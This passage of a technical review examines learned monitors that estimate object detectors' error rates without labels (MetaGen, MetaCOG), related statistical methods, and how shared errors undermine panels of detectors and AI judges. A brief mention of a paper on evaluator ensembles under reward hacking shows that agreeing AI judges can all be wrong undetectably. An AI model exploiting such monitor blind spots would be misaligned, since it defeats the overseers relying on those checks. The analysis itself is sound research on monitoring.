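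The camera's position may be the hardest of these to supply outside a laboratory. The robot in Elfring and colleagues' tutorial has the opposite problem, because it is given the landmarks' positions and has to infer its own. Berke and colleagues think a program might be able to infer the camera's path as well, but they don't pursue this. If a program had to infer both the objects' positions and the camera's, any detection in the wrong place could also be explained by a wrong estimate of the camera's position.

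Independence is a doubtful assumption for video, because neighbouring frames look alike and a detector often makes the same mistake in all of them. In the worked example, five reports in a row favoured detector A by 7.7 to 1. If the five frames were identical, they would contain no more information than one frame, and the odds should have been $0.65/0.35$, or 1.9 to 1.

The form of the table also determines which errors the program can represent. If a detector tends to call motorcycles bicycles, MetaGen records a high miss rate for motorcycles and a high false-alarm rate for bicycles, but not the link between them. Berke and colleagues note that the same method could learn a confusion matrix, a table of how often the detector mistakes each category for every other. This would need far more data, because a confusion matrix for 100 categories has 10,000 entries instead of 200.

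Some of these assumptions are false for real detectors. Berke and colleagues tested whether the errors of three neural detectors followed the distributions that MetaCOG uses. The false alarms did not follow a Poisson distribution for any of the three detectors, and the detections did not follow a geometric distribution in any of the 15 combinations of detector and category. MetaCOG still made all three detectors more accurate, which they take as a sign that the method tolerates some wrong assumptions. That is a reasonable conclusion about these distributions, but the test doesn't show what happens when objects move or the program has the wrong camera positions.

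In the simulations, the researchers drew the detectors' error rates from the same Beta distribution that the program used as its prior, or starting beliefs, so the prior was exactly right. This made the test easier, because the buyer of a closed detector would have to guess the prior.

### A partly engineered monitor

MetaGen and MetaCOG are thus partly learned and partly designed. Their designers decide what an error is, which errors the table can record and what counts as evidence for them, and the models learn the error rates from experience.

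MetaGen still differs from the hand-written monitors. The rule about flickering cars that Kang and colleagues tested also depends on object permanence, but it treats a missing car the same way for every detector. MetaGen uses the same assumption to learn how its particular detector behaves, and weights a missing car accordingly. If it were attached to two different detectors, it would produce two different tables, and neither the designer nor the user would have to know in advance how the detectors differ.

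The engineered assumption that objects persist is necessary. Without it, any set of outputs could have come from a perfect detector, so the system would have no basis for learning the detector's error rates.

Like McNN's monitor, a learned monitor of this kind cannot represent a new kind of fact until someone redesigns it. Suppose a detector misses 20% of motorcycles by day and 80% at night. If half the scenes are at night, MetaGen will estimate a miss rate of around 50%, which is too high for day and too low for night. More scenes would reduce the uncertainty in that estimate without correcting it, because the table has no column for the time of day.

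## Whether learning the error rates works better than assuming them

A designer could fill in MetaGen's or MetaCOG's table of error rates with fixed guesses instead of having the model learn them. To test whether learning works better, Berke's group compared each model with a lesioned copy, which has the same structure and receives the same percepts but keeps its error rates frozen at the average of the starting beliefs. The group presented the MetaGen results at a machine learning workshop in 2020 and published the MetaCOG results in a conference paper in 2024.

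### Simulated detectors

To test MetaGen, Berke and colleagues simulated 35,000 vision systems, each with its own miss rate and false-alarm rate for five object categories. Each system processed 75 scenes, with 5 to 15 frames per scene. A model got credit for a scene only if it named exactly the right set of objects, which random guessing would do about 8% of the time.

| Method | Scenes entirely correct |
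|---|---|
| MetaGen with learned error rates | 85.6% |
| Lesioned MetaGen | 80.7% |
| Majority vote | 80.3% |
| Vote with a threshold fitted to the ground truth | 83.1% |

The lesioned model did hardly better than a majority vote, and a short calculation suggests why. Its frozen miss rate and false-alarm rate are both 1/6. If a detector reports an object in $k$ frames out of $n$, the ratio between the probability of those reports with the object present and with it absent is

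$$\frac{(5/6)^k\,(1/6)^{n-k}}{(1/6)^k\,(5/6)^{n-k}} = 5^{2k-n}.$$

This is greater than 1 exactly when the detector reports the object in more than half the frames. The lesioned model is therefore nearly the same as a majority vote, and its prior for scenes matters only when the vote is close. In the motorcycle video, it would treat the six car reports as 25 to 1 evidence for a car and the four motorcycle reports as 25 to 1 evidence against a motorcycle, and both conclusions would be wrong. The model's structure adds very little until the model learns how the error rates differ.

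Berke and colleagues also used the true scenes to find the best threshold for voting, which was 54% of the frames. With at most 15 frames per scene, raising the threshold from 50% to 54% can only affect ties and votes of 7 out of 13 or 8 out of 15. Even so, the change closed about half the gap between the majority vote and MetaGen. MetaGen's remaining lead of 2.5 points is impressive for a model without access to the true scenes, but fitting a single threshold to all 35,000 systems uses much less of the information in those scenes than counting each system's errors would.

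The averages combine scenes with very different results. Most of the simulated systems made few errors, and a majority vote was nearly always right when no more than 15% of a system's present-or-absent judgements were wrong. MetaGen's lead over the majority vote was largest in scenes where 34% of the judgements were wrong. It got 58.9% of those scenes right, while the majority vote got 19.2%. That comparison doesn't include the lesioned model, which probably scored close to the majority vote for the reason given above.

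Learning also has a disadvantage at the start. MetaGen got only 76.6% of the first scenes right, which is below the lesioned model's average, probably because its particles started with random tables while the lesioned model used a sensible average from the beginning. By the fortieth scene, MetaGen had reached 84.9%, and the typical error in its estimates had fallen from about 10 percentage points to 4 for false-alarm rates and 6 for miss rates. Miss rates are harder to learn because a detector can only miss an object that is present, and each category appeared in only about a third of the scenes.

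In the MetaCOG paper, Berke and colleagues ran a similar test on 40,000 simulated detectors, using a simplified MetaCOG that ignored positions. The learning model reached 93.8%, compared with 91.2% for the lesioned model. These scores are higher than MetaGen's in part because the new measure credited partly correct answers. The learning model again started below the lesioned one, at 88.8%. It did better than the lesioned model when at least 12% of a detector's judgements were wrong, and its advantage peaked at 21.8 points when 42% were wrong.

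The simulated error rates came from the models' own prior, so no single guess could have been much better than the lesioned model's frozen rates. This made the lesioned model a fair comparison. But the learning model benefited from the same prior, and the simulated errors were independent, as that model assumes.

### Three neural detectors in rendered rooms

The main MetaCOG experiment used real detectors on artificial scenes. Berke and colleagues found no existing dataset with everything they needed, including camera positions and the objects' locations in space, so they rendered 100 scenes of a carpeted room. Each contained one to three objects, which could be potted plants, chairs, bowls, televisions or umbrellas. A moving camera took 20 images of each scene. MetaCOG learned the detectors' error rates from 50 scenes without being given the right answers, and the researchers tested it on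 the other 50.

The detectors were Faster R-CNN (2015), RetinaNet (2017) and DETR (2020), all trained on ordinary photographs. For each image, the score is the number of correctly located objects divided by the number of different objects reported or present. For example, if an image shows a chair and a plant, and the detector correctly locates the chair, misses the plant and reports a bowl, it scores one third. The table gives the average scores on the test scenes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

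| Detector | Detector alone | Lesioned MetaCOG | MetaCOG |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 0.54 (0.50–0.57) | 0.56 (0.50–0.63) | 0.72 (0.65–0.77) |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.69 (0.64–0.74) | 0.58 (0.52–0.64) | 0.76 (0.71–0.82) |
| DETR | 0.16 (0.13–0.18) | 0.31 (0.24–0.38) | 0.32 (0.24–0.39) |

The results with RetinaNet are the clearest evidence for learning the error rates. The lesioned model barely improved on RetinaNet's own output, while learning the error rates added another 16 points. Both models had the same camera positions and the same assumptions about objects, so these can't explain the difference.

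With Faster R-CNN, the lesioned model did considerably worse than the detector alone. The lesioned model's error rates were frozen at values equivalent to missing half of all visible objects and producing an average of one false alarm per category in each image, or five in total. Faster R-CNN produced fewer than 0.05 false alarms per category in each image, so the lesioned model gave too little weight to reports that were nearly always right.

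A simplified calculation that ignores positions shows how much the false-alarm rate affects the evidence from a chair report. With a miss rate of one half and a rate of one false alarm per image, the probability of at least one chair report is 0.63 without a chair and 0.82 with one, so a report raises the odds of a chair by a factor of only 1.3. With the same miss rate and 0.05 false alarms per image, the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.52, and the factor is about 11. Berke and colleagues conclude that a misleading metacognition may sometimes be worse than none.

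The comparison may overstate the benefit of learning, because the frozen rates were the average of deliberately vague starting beliefs. They included five false alarms per image, which nobody who had looked at a few of Faster R-CNN's outputs would have expected. A designer who guessed 0.1 might have got most of the benefit without any learning. Berke and colleagues did not test rates chosen by someone familiar with the detector.

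The poor starting point also makes MetaCOG's improvement look more impressive. After 50 scenes, the squared error of its estimates had fallen by 96.1% on average, but much of that drop came from moving away from a very bad initial guess. The correlation of 0.88 between the estimated and true rates is better evidence that MetaCOG had learned how the detectors behave.

### Why learning did not help with DETR

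DETR scored badly mainly because of how the researchers prepared its output. Users usually ignore a detector's reports below a confidence threshold, but setting that threshold normally requires labelled images. Berke and colleagues instead kept the five most confident reports in each image. This rarely affected the other two detectors, but DETR often produced more than five. No scene had more than three objects, so at least two of any five reports were false or repeated. By the standard measure of detector quality, which takes confidence into account, DETR was the best of the three, with 0.49 against 0.41 for Faster R-CNN and 0.36 for RetinaNet.

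With all these extra reports, the high error rates assumed by the lesioned model were roughly right. DETR's miss rate was around 0.5 for most categories, and it reported 0.79 nonexistent umbrellas per image. MetaCOG estimated the umbrella rate at only 0.25, perhaps because it accepted some of the nonexistent umbrellas as real. The two models scored about the same because the lesioned model's assumed rates happened to be good, while the rates MetaCOG learned were mediocre.

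This is hard to reconcile with the simulations, in which learning helped most when the detectors were bad. The most likely explanation is that the simulated errors fit the model's assumptions, while DETR's false alarms violated them more than the other two detectors' false alarms did. If so, learning may fail with some of the detectors that most need correcting.

The doubling of DETR's score, from 0.16 to 0.32, is also less impressive than it looks. MetaCOG doesn't use confidence scores once it has the five reports. The experiment did not test a confidence threshold chosen on another set of labelled photographs, which might have removed many of the false alarms without a monitor.

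### A harder set of rooms

Berke and colleagues also tested Faster R-CNN in five different rooms with up to six objects per scene, and gave MetaCOG five times as many rounds of search. The detector alone scored 0.57, MetaCOG 0.60 and the lesioned model 0.46. MetaCOG still led the lesioned model by 14 points, but its lead over the detector alone shrank from 7 points to 3, and the confidence intervals overlapped almost completely.

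The smaller lead, over the detector alone, matters more to someone buying a detector, because the alternative to MetaCOG is usually no monitor at all. The lesioned comparison tests only whether MetaCOG's learned rates are better than its starting ones. For Faster R-CNN they clearly are, but most of that advantage comes from avoiding the harm the starting rates would have caused.

### Retraining the detector on MetaCOG's inferences

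MetaCOG's conclusions about a scene can also serve as training labels. Berke and colleagues projected the objects it inferred in the first 50 scenes back onto the 1,000 images, drew a 50-by-50-pixel box around each, and trained Faster R-CNN on the result as if the labels were correct. This experiment used a learned monitor to guide training, whereas Suresh's group used fixed rules.

| | Score on the test scenes |
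|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN before retraining | 0.69 |
| MetaCOG with the original detector | 0.76 |
| Faster R-CNN after retraining | 0.81 |
| MetaCOG with the retrained detector | 0.85 |

The retrained detector did better than MetaCOG, the monitor that produced its training labels. This is possible if the correct labels follow a consistent pattern and the wrong ones are scattered, because the detector then learns mostly from the pattern. The retrained detector works on single images without camera positions, so its improvement doesn't depend on having more information at test time than the original detector, although MetaCOG needed camera positions to produce the labels.

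The test scenes showed the same room and the same five object models as the training scenes, so the detector may have learned what those particular objects look like. The researchers also didn't retrain it on other labels for comparison, such as its own most confident reports or the lesioned model's conclusions, so it is unclear how much of the 12-point gain came from the learned error rates.

Other research suggests that agreement between views can be enough for some improvement. In *Look Around and Learn*, Scarpellini, Rosa and colleagues (2023) had a robot explore buildings and combine its detections in a three-dimensional map. The map gave each object a single label, which the system projected back onto the images and used to retrain the detector. This improved the detector by 6.2% in simulation and 9.97% on a real robot, without any estimate of its error rates. The gains aren't comparable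 with MetaCOG's, because the study measured accuracy differently and the method also taught the robot to seek out objects on which its detections disagreed.

*Forehead ROI Localization under Real-World Imaging Degradations via Cross-View Pseudo-Labeling* (2026) compares a detector trained on labels that are both confident and consistent between views with one trained on labels selected by confidence alone. MetaCOG's retraining test needs this kind of control. Adding a third set of labels, corrected with learned error rates, would isolate what those rates contribute.

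### Evidence from real video

All the scored tests of MetaGen and MetaCOG use simulated detections or rendered rooms. They cover only five object categories, and the newest detector dates from 2020. MetaCOG's objects never move, and it is always given the camera's location. No independent group appears to have replicated the results, and MetaCOG seems to have had no direct successor in 2025 or 2026.

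The best independent support comes from older research on tracking moving objects, where engineers face the same problem. A tracker needs to know how common false detections, or "clutter", are. Punchihewa, Vo and colleagues (2017), in *Multiple Object Tracking in Unknown Backgrounds with Labeled Random Finite Sets*, built a tracker that learns the clutter rate and the probability of detection as it follows objects. On a real street video, it found several objects missed by a standard tracker of the same type that used a guessed rate of 60 false detections per frame.

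This resembles the lesioned comparison, but with moving objects and error rates that change over time. However, the evidence from real video is limited because Punchihewa and colleagues used two short sequences and illustrated the improvement with example frames instead of reporting an accuracy score. Their tracker also learned one overall clutter rate, whereas MetaCOG learns a separate rate for each category.

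Their simulations also show that the method of learning matters. In the easiest scenario, with about 10 false detections per frame, an earlier filter that also estimated both rates did much worse than the new one. It failed completely when detections became less reliable or clutter increased. *An Overview of Multi-Object Estimation via Labeled Random Finite Set* (2024) lists several other methods for estimating these rates from the observations. MetaCOG uses mathematics from this field to match detections with objects, so the idea of learning a detector's error rates from its output is less isolated than it might seem from the literature on metacognition.

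### The missing comparison with hand-built monitors

The MetaGen and MetaCOG papers mention the metacognitive networks only as related work, and no published experiment seems to compare the two approaches directly. Shakarian's 2026 review of artificial metacognition cites neither paper. It also says the field needs datasets and benchmarks, which would make such comparisons easier.

MetaCOG could beat its lesioned copy by any margin and still do worse than a good set of hand-written rules. The lesioned model's error rates are fixed, but they aren't based on any knowledge of the detector, whereas a hand-built monitor is based on its designer's knowledge of what is likely to go wrong. The metacognitive networks also do a different job from a fixed monitor, since they use correct labels to steer training, and they have no table of error rates to freeze.

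Leiva, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran a fairer test in *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models*, giving a learned monitor and a hand-written one the same job of flagging errors by six detectors. Each detector was trained on simulated aerial images in different weather. The hand-written monitor used clues such as whether a supposed pedestrian was on a street or whether an object was an unusual size for its category. The learned monitor compared each detection's internal features with those of earlier detections and estimated the probability of an error. Another program then combined the detectors' reports, leaving out those the monitor had flagged.

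The final scores differed by less than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two monitors caught different errors, but using both made no meaningful difference to the score. This may be because monitoring contributed little. The learned monitor caught only 19% of errors on average, and on ordinary images the whole system did no better than a majority vote.

The experiment also provides little evidence about MetaCOG in particular. Leiva and colleagues' learned monitor needs labelled errors to train on and access to each detector's internal features, so it could not monitor a closed detector without labels. Before combining the reports, the researchers also used the ground truth to remove every detection that matched no real object. This excluded errors that MetaCOG is designed to catch, such as the nonexistent car in the motorcycle video.

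## When error rates can be learned without knowing the right answers

Berke and colleagues' central claim is that a system can learn its own error rates without feedback. Statisticians have worked on the same problem since at least the 1970s, mostly in medicine, where doctors often have to judge a test's accuracy without knowing which patients are ill. The statisticians' results show fairly exactly when the claim holds.

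### Doctors and tests of unknown accuracy

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated how often individual observers make mistakes in patient records when the true answers are unavailable. In their best-known example, five anaesthetists rated the same patients' fitness for surgery. The method starts with a guess at each patient's true state, such as the majority opinion, and counts each anaesthetist's errors against it. It then uses those error rates to weight the ratings and improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. MetaGen does something close to this with its particle filter, with frames in place of anaesthetists and scenes in place of patients.

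In *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, Hui and Walter (1980) needed only two tests to estimate error rates, as long as doctors gave both to two populations where the disease was not equally common. The six unknowns are the false-positive and false-negative rates of each test and the prevalence in each population. Each population provides three independent proportions (both tests positive, only the first, only the second), so there are also six equations.

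Hui and Walter applied this to two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases, close to the 3.0% and 3.3% missed among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by culture. This comparison did not check the estimates of false positives. Hui and Walter considered it reasonable to assume independent errors when two tests have "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test, but their own example used two skin tests, which could easily share false positives.

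Berke and colleagues do not draw this connection. Neither the MetaGen paper, which lists 30 references, nor the MetaCOG paper cites any of this literature. In the later paper, they hypothesize that assumptions about objects will make the error rates learnable. This has been proved for a simplified version of the problem.

### Three frames per scene

Suppose that a car is present in a fraction $p$ of scenes. The detector reports it with probability $h$ in each frame when it is there (the hit rate, or 1 minus the miss rate) and with probability $f$ when it isn't. The probability of a report in a single frame is

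$$m_1 = ph + (1-p)f.$$

A program can estimate $m_1$ by counting reports, but this gives it one equation for three unknowns. If the car stays put and errors in different frames are independent once the contents of the scene are fixed, two more frames add two more equations. The probabilities of reports in two particular frames and in all three are

$$m_2 = ph^2 + (1-p)f^2, \qquad m_3 = ph^3 + (1-p)f^3.$$

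With $p = 0.5$, $h = 0.9$ and $f = 0.4$, the three values are 0.65, 0.485 and 0.3965. To work backwards from them, let $s = h + f$ and $q = hf$. Both $h$ and $f$ satisfy $x^2 = sx - q$, so $m_2 = sm_1 - q$ and $m_3 = sm_2 - qm_1$. Eliminating $q$ gives

$$s = \frac{m_3 - m_1m_2}{m_2 - m_1^2} = \frac{0.08125}{0.0625} = 1.3, \qquad q = 1.3 \times 0.65 - 0.485 = 0.36.$$

The two numbers that add up to 1.3 and multiply to 0.36 are 0.9 and 0.4. The equation for $m_1$ then gives $p = 0.5$.

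The equations don't determine which of the two numbers is the hit rate. A detector with $h = 0.4$ and $f = 0.9$ would produce the same reports if "present" and "absent" changed places, so that a $p$ of 0.3 became 0.7. Assuming that $h$ is greater than $f$, so that the detector reports cars more often when there are some, removes the ambiguity. Hui and Walter's equations also have a swapped solution, which they exclude by assuming that the standard test has some practical value. MetaGen's starting beliefs also remove the ambiguity, because they make error rates above 0.5 very unlikely.

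Two frames per scene are not enough to determine the error rates. A detector with $h = 0.775$ and $f = 0.15$, in a world where 80% of scenes contain a car, has the same $m_1$ and $m_2$ as the detector above. Only the distribution of reports over three or more frames distinguishes the two.

| Frames with a report, out of three | $p = 0.5$, $h = 0.9$, $f = 0.4$ | $p = 0.8$, $h = 0.775$, $f = 0.15$ |
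|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 13.2% |
| One | 23.0% | 15.9% |
| Two | 26.6% | 33.6% |
| Three | 39.7% | 37.3% |

The differences are small, so with only three frames per scene a program would need roughly a hundred scenes to tell these detectors apart. More frames per scene would reduce that number.

The solution also breaks down when its denominator, $m_2 - m_1^2 = p(1-p)(h-f)^2$, is zero. This happens if the detector's reports are unrelated to what is there, or if the car is always present or always absent. For example, reports from a camera pointed at one permanently parked car can't reveal whether the detector has a high hit rate or a high false-alarm rate. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) shows that, for a broad class of such models, a randomly chosen set of rates will almost surely avoid these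 exceptions. But close to an exception, the estimates are very sensitive to chance variation in the reports.

Vandermeulen and Scott (2015) prove in *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* that if there are $m$ kinds of scene, $2m - 1$ independent observations of each scene are always enough to recover the pattern of reports each kind produces, while $2m - 2$ are sometimes too few. For two kinds of scene, "car" and "no car", that means three frames. MetaGen's five categories allow 31 different non-empty scenes, which would require 61 frames in the worst case. Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher (2022) prove in *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples* that far fewer are enough when the kinds of scene produce sufficiently distinct patterns of reports. For MetaGen, three frames are enough if each category's hit rate differs from its false-alarm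 rate.

Error rates can also be learned without strict object permanence. Allman and colleagues cover hidden Markov models, in which the contents of each frame depend on those of the frame before. If a car comes and goes with steady probabilities of arriving and leaving, three consecutive frames still determine the error rates in all but exceptional cases. Some persistence is essential, because one frame has to carry information about the next.

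MetaGen's simulations satisfied all these conditions, so the theorems predict its success there. It is harder to know what happens when errors are not independent.

### A curtain that looks like a chair

Suppose a detector mistakes a certain patterned curtain for a chair from every angle. Of the rooms it sees, 30% contain a chair, 20% contain the curtain and no chair, and 50% contain neither. It reports a chair in 90% of frames from rooms with a chair or the curtain, and in 5% of frames from rooms with neither.

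A program that has only these reports will find that half the rooms produce chair reports 90% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. It will conclude that half the rooms contain a chair and that the false-alarm rate is 5%. In fact 30% contain one, and the detector reports a chair in 29% of the frames from rooms without any. The two explanations give every sequence of reports the same probability, so more rooms would only make the program more certain of the wrong answer. MetaCOG's geometry wouldn't help either, because the curtain hangs in one place and lines drawn from different camera positions would cross there, just as they would for a real chair.

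*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves a similar result for panels of AI judges. Each judge's score is the true value plus an error shared by all the judges and an error of its own. Disagreement is the spread of the scores around their average, which the shared error doesn't affect because it shifts every score equally. The judges can therefore agree closely and all be wrong, and this can't be detected from their scores without an outside reference or further assumptions.

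Milder dependence can sometimes be detected, but only when the data provide more independent proportions than there are unknowns to estimate. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) reviews a study in which three radiologists examined chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for thickening of the lining of the lungs. The estimated miss rates were 24%, 36% and 25%. The second radiologist may have been less accurate, but Walter and Irwig point out that the first and third may instead have tended to make the same mistakes. Three observers give seven independent proportions, all of which are needed to estimate the seven unknowns, so the assumption of independence can't be tested. A fourth observer would leave six proportions to test it with. Ten video frames also provide more than enough proportions, but the curtain would pass any such test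 because its reports fit the independent model perfectly.

### New viewpoints and second detectors

A new viewpoint helps when the error depends on the angle. A shadow that looks like a chair in one video frame will probably look like a chair in the next, but from across the room it may look like a shadow. Berke and colleagues give the example of an object that appears at the edge of someone's vision and disappears when they look straight at it. Moving the camera brings the errors in different frames closer to the independence that the derivation requires, but it doesn't help with a curtain that the detector misidentifies from every angle.

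For that, the program could add a second detector with different faults. Suppose that this one isn't fooled by the curtain.

| Rooms | Share | First detector reports a chair | Second detector reports a chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a chair | 30% | 90% of frames | 90% of frames |
| With the curtain and no chair | 20% | 90% of frames | 5% of frames |
| With neither | 50% | 5% of frames | 5% of frames |

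The curtain rooms now stand out because the detectors disagree there in frame after frame. The program can infer that at least one detector makes a systematic error, but not which one, because the reports would be the same if the second detector were failing to recognise a certain style of chair.

A third detector may settle the matter if its errors are independent of the others'. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, base their estimates on how the outputs of several classifiers vary together. When the errors are independent, the covariance between the reports of detectors $i$ and $j$ is

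$$c_{ij} = p(1-p)(h_i - f_i)(h_j - f_j),$$

so $c_{12}c_{13}/c_{23} = p(1-p)(h_1-f_1)^2$, which measures how well the first detector separates rooms with a chair from rooms without one. The same formula shows how the method goes wrong. If the first two detectors are both fooled by the curtain, $c_{12}$ is too large. This raises the estimates for those two and lowers the estimate for the third, which divides by $c_{12}$. The only detector that sees the curtain correctly then looks worse than it is.

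A simpler approach is to take the rate at which two models agree as an estimate of accuracy. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) works out when this is valid. For yes-or-no questions,

$$\text{accuracy of the first} - \text{agreement} = e_2 - 2e_{12},$$

where $e_2$ is the second model's error rate and $e_{12}$ is how often both are wrong. Agreement equals accuracy only if the first model shares exactly half of the second one's errors. If it shares more, agreement makes it look too good. Two copies of one bad detector agree all the time.

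### How often models share their mistakes

Most of the recent evidence on whether a second model's errors are different enough concerns language models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. The two best models available may therefore have less independent errors than two mediocre ones.

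Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. The number of independent votes that $k$ judges with correlation $\rho$ are worth is

$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho},$$

which is 2.2 for these nine and would stay below 2.6 however many similar judges joined them. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli also tried Dawid and Skene's method. It and other standard ways of weighting votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

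Some of these shared errors may not be real errors, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. However, differences in difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the gap on the main dataset. Models also share errors on law exams, where the right answers are less open to dispute. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) finds that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

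Adding judges can even be misleading. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) calculates that twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 remove only as much bias as 1.1 independent evaluators would, while their random noise falls to 0.29 of a single evaluator's. The panel's verdicts become much more consistent but hardly more correct, and a long video of the curtain would have the same effect on MetaGen's conclusions.

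Choosing models from different families seems to help less than one would hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates $e_1$ and $e_2$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, this happens at the rate

$$e_1e_2 + \rho\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}.$$

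If two models wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors raises that to about 2.5%. Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to read the judgements of 15 models from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, shared acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Each model's accuracy mattered at least as much as the difference between the models.

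These figures don't apply directly to object detectors, but they make it unsafe to assume that two detectors trained on similar photographs will make independent errors. The three detectors in the main MetaCOG experiment all learned from the same photograph collection.

### Known constraints and a few labels

Knowledge about the world can expose an error that every detector shares, such as mistaking a curtain for a chair. A chair has depth, stands on something and hides what is behind it. A program with this information can reject a "chair" that is flat and hangs from a rail, even if the detector reports it in every frame. MetaCOG assumes only that objects stay in place and don't overlap. The curtain violates neither assumption, so they can't expose the error.

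Logical constraints work the same way. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) uses rules such as "an item can't belong to two mutually exclusive classes". When classifiers break a rule, at least one must be wrong. By combining these violations with agreement between classifiers, the method estimated accuracy to within a few percentage points on four datasets without labels.

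Gorbett and colleagues use a constraint to prove that errors exist, without assuming that models err independently. They give each model two claims, exactly one of which is true, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error, even if we don't know which claim is false. Suppose that both models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in 6 of those they also accept the true one. The test detects those 6 errors. It misses the other 4, because the models consistently reject the true claim and accept the false one, which looks the same as agreeing on the truth. MetaCOG misses the curtain in a similar way. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that the test caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' answers.

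Labels are the most dependable remedy because they don't rely on the detectors. In the curtain example, 40% of the rooms in which the program infers a chair have none. If someone checked ten of those rooms at random, the chance of finding a chair in all ten would be $0.6^{10}$, or 0.6%. So ten labels would almost certainly reveal the fault, whereas the program could not detect it from a million unlabelled rooms.

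Measuring the fault precisely takes many more correct answers. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that a judge model no more capable than the model it evaluates can at best halve the number needed. Kim and colleagues also recommend checking each pair of judge and model against correct answers, because judges overrate models less accurate than themselves.

Old labels can also help. *Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data* (2022) considers a classifier whose data may have changed in the months since its training. Two classifiers and one new unlabelled dataset give only three equations for five unknowns, so the method also uses the error rates from the original test data, with suitable allowance for uncertainty. This is risky if the new conditions have changed the error rates a lot. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data*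 (2024) instead follows Hui and Walter in using several populations, and extends their method to data that arrive in a continuous stream.

Even a perfectly measured error rate wouldn't correct the program's mistakes in the curtain rooms. Once the program has learned that 40% of its inferred chairs are false, it can lower its confidence in all of them, but its reports from rooms with a chair and rooms with the curtain are still the same. To tell the rooms apart, it needs information that differs between them, such as the image itself or the detector's internal signals, and examples from which to learn what the difference means.

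## Monitors trained on labelled errors

A monitor can learn what a detector's mistakes look like if someone marks a sample of the detector's reports as right or wrong. Like MetaCOG, it learns about one particular detector from experience. It also needs correct answers, as McNN's monitor does, but only while it is learning. With suitable examples, it could learn to reject the detector's report of a chair when the object is a curtain that looks like one.

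### Uncertainty added later or built in

Most classifiers already attach a confidence score to each label, so the simplest approach is to correct the score. In Platt scaling, which John Platt proposed in 1999, a raw score $s$ becomes a probability that the label is right:

$$\Pr(\text{right} \mid s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}.$$

The labelled sample determines $a$ and $b$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, a score of 2 would mean 88% confidence. If only 60% of the chair reports with that score are right, the fit might give $a = 0.5$ and $b = -0.6$, which lowers the confidence to 60%. Platt scaling works on a closed detector because it needs only the scores and the correct answers. But if the curtain gets the same score as a real chair, it lowers the confidence in both.

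A single probability also leaves out the reason for the doubt. A network may be unsure because an image looks like two familiar things at once, or because it looks like nothing in the training data. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, train a network to separate the two. For each of $K$ classes it outputs an amount of evidence $e_k$, which is never negative. These amounts determine the probability $p_k$ of each class and an overall uncertainty $u$:

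$$S = \sum_{k=1}^{K}(e_k+1), \qquad p_k = \frac{e_k+1}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}.$$

For a network that recognises the ten digits, the formulas give these results:

| Evidence | Probability of "1" | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 40 for "1" | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| 20 for "1" and 20 for "7" | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| 5.5 for "1" | 0.42 | 0.65 |

A shape that barely resembles a digit and a digit halfway between a 1 and a 7 can both have a 0.42 probability of being a 1, but the uncertainty is much higher for the strange shape.

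The evidential network learns from ordinary labelled images. Training rewards evidence for the correct class and penalises evidence for the others, and the penalty grows over the first ten passes through the data. Sensoy and colleagues tested the network by gradually rotating a handwritten 1. An ordinary network classified it as a 2 at 60 to 100 degrees and as a 5 at 110 to 130, both with high probability. The evidential network's probabilities fell sharply after about 50 degrees, and its uncertainty rose.

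*Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes this high uncertainty away from the training data as a deliberate result of the starting assumptions and the penalty. High uncertainty is still not guaranteed, because the network has learned what counts as evidence only from familiar images. An unfamiliar object that shares features with a familiar one could produce a lot of evidence, so the network might still confidently label the curtain a "chair".

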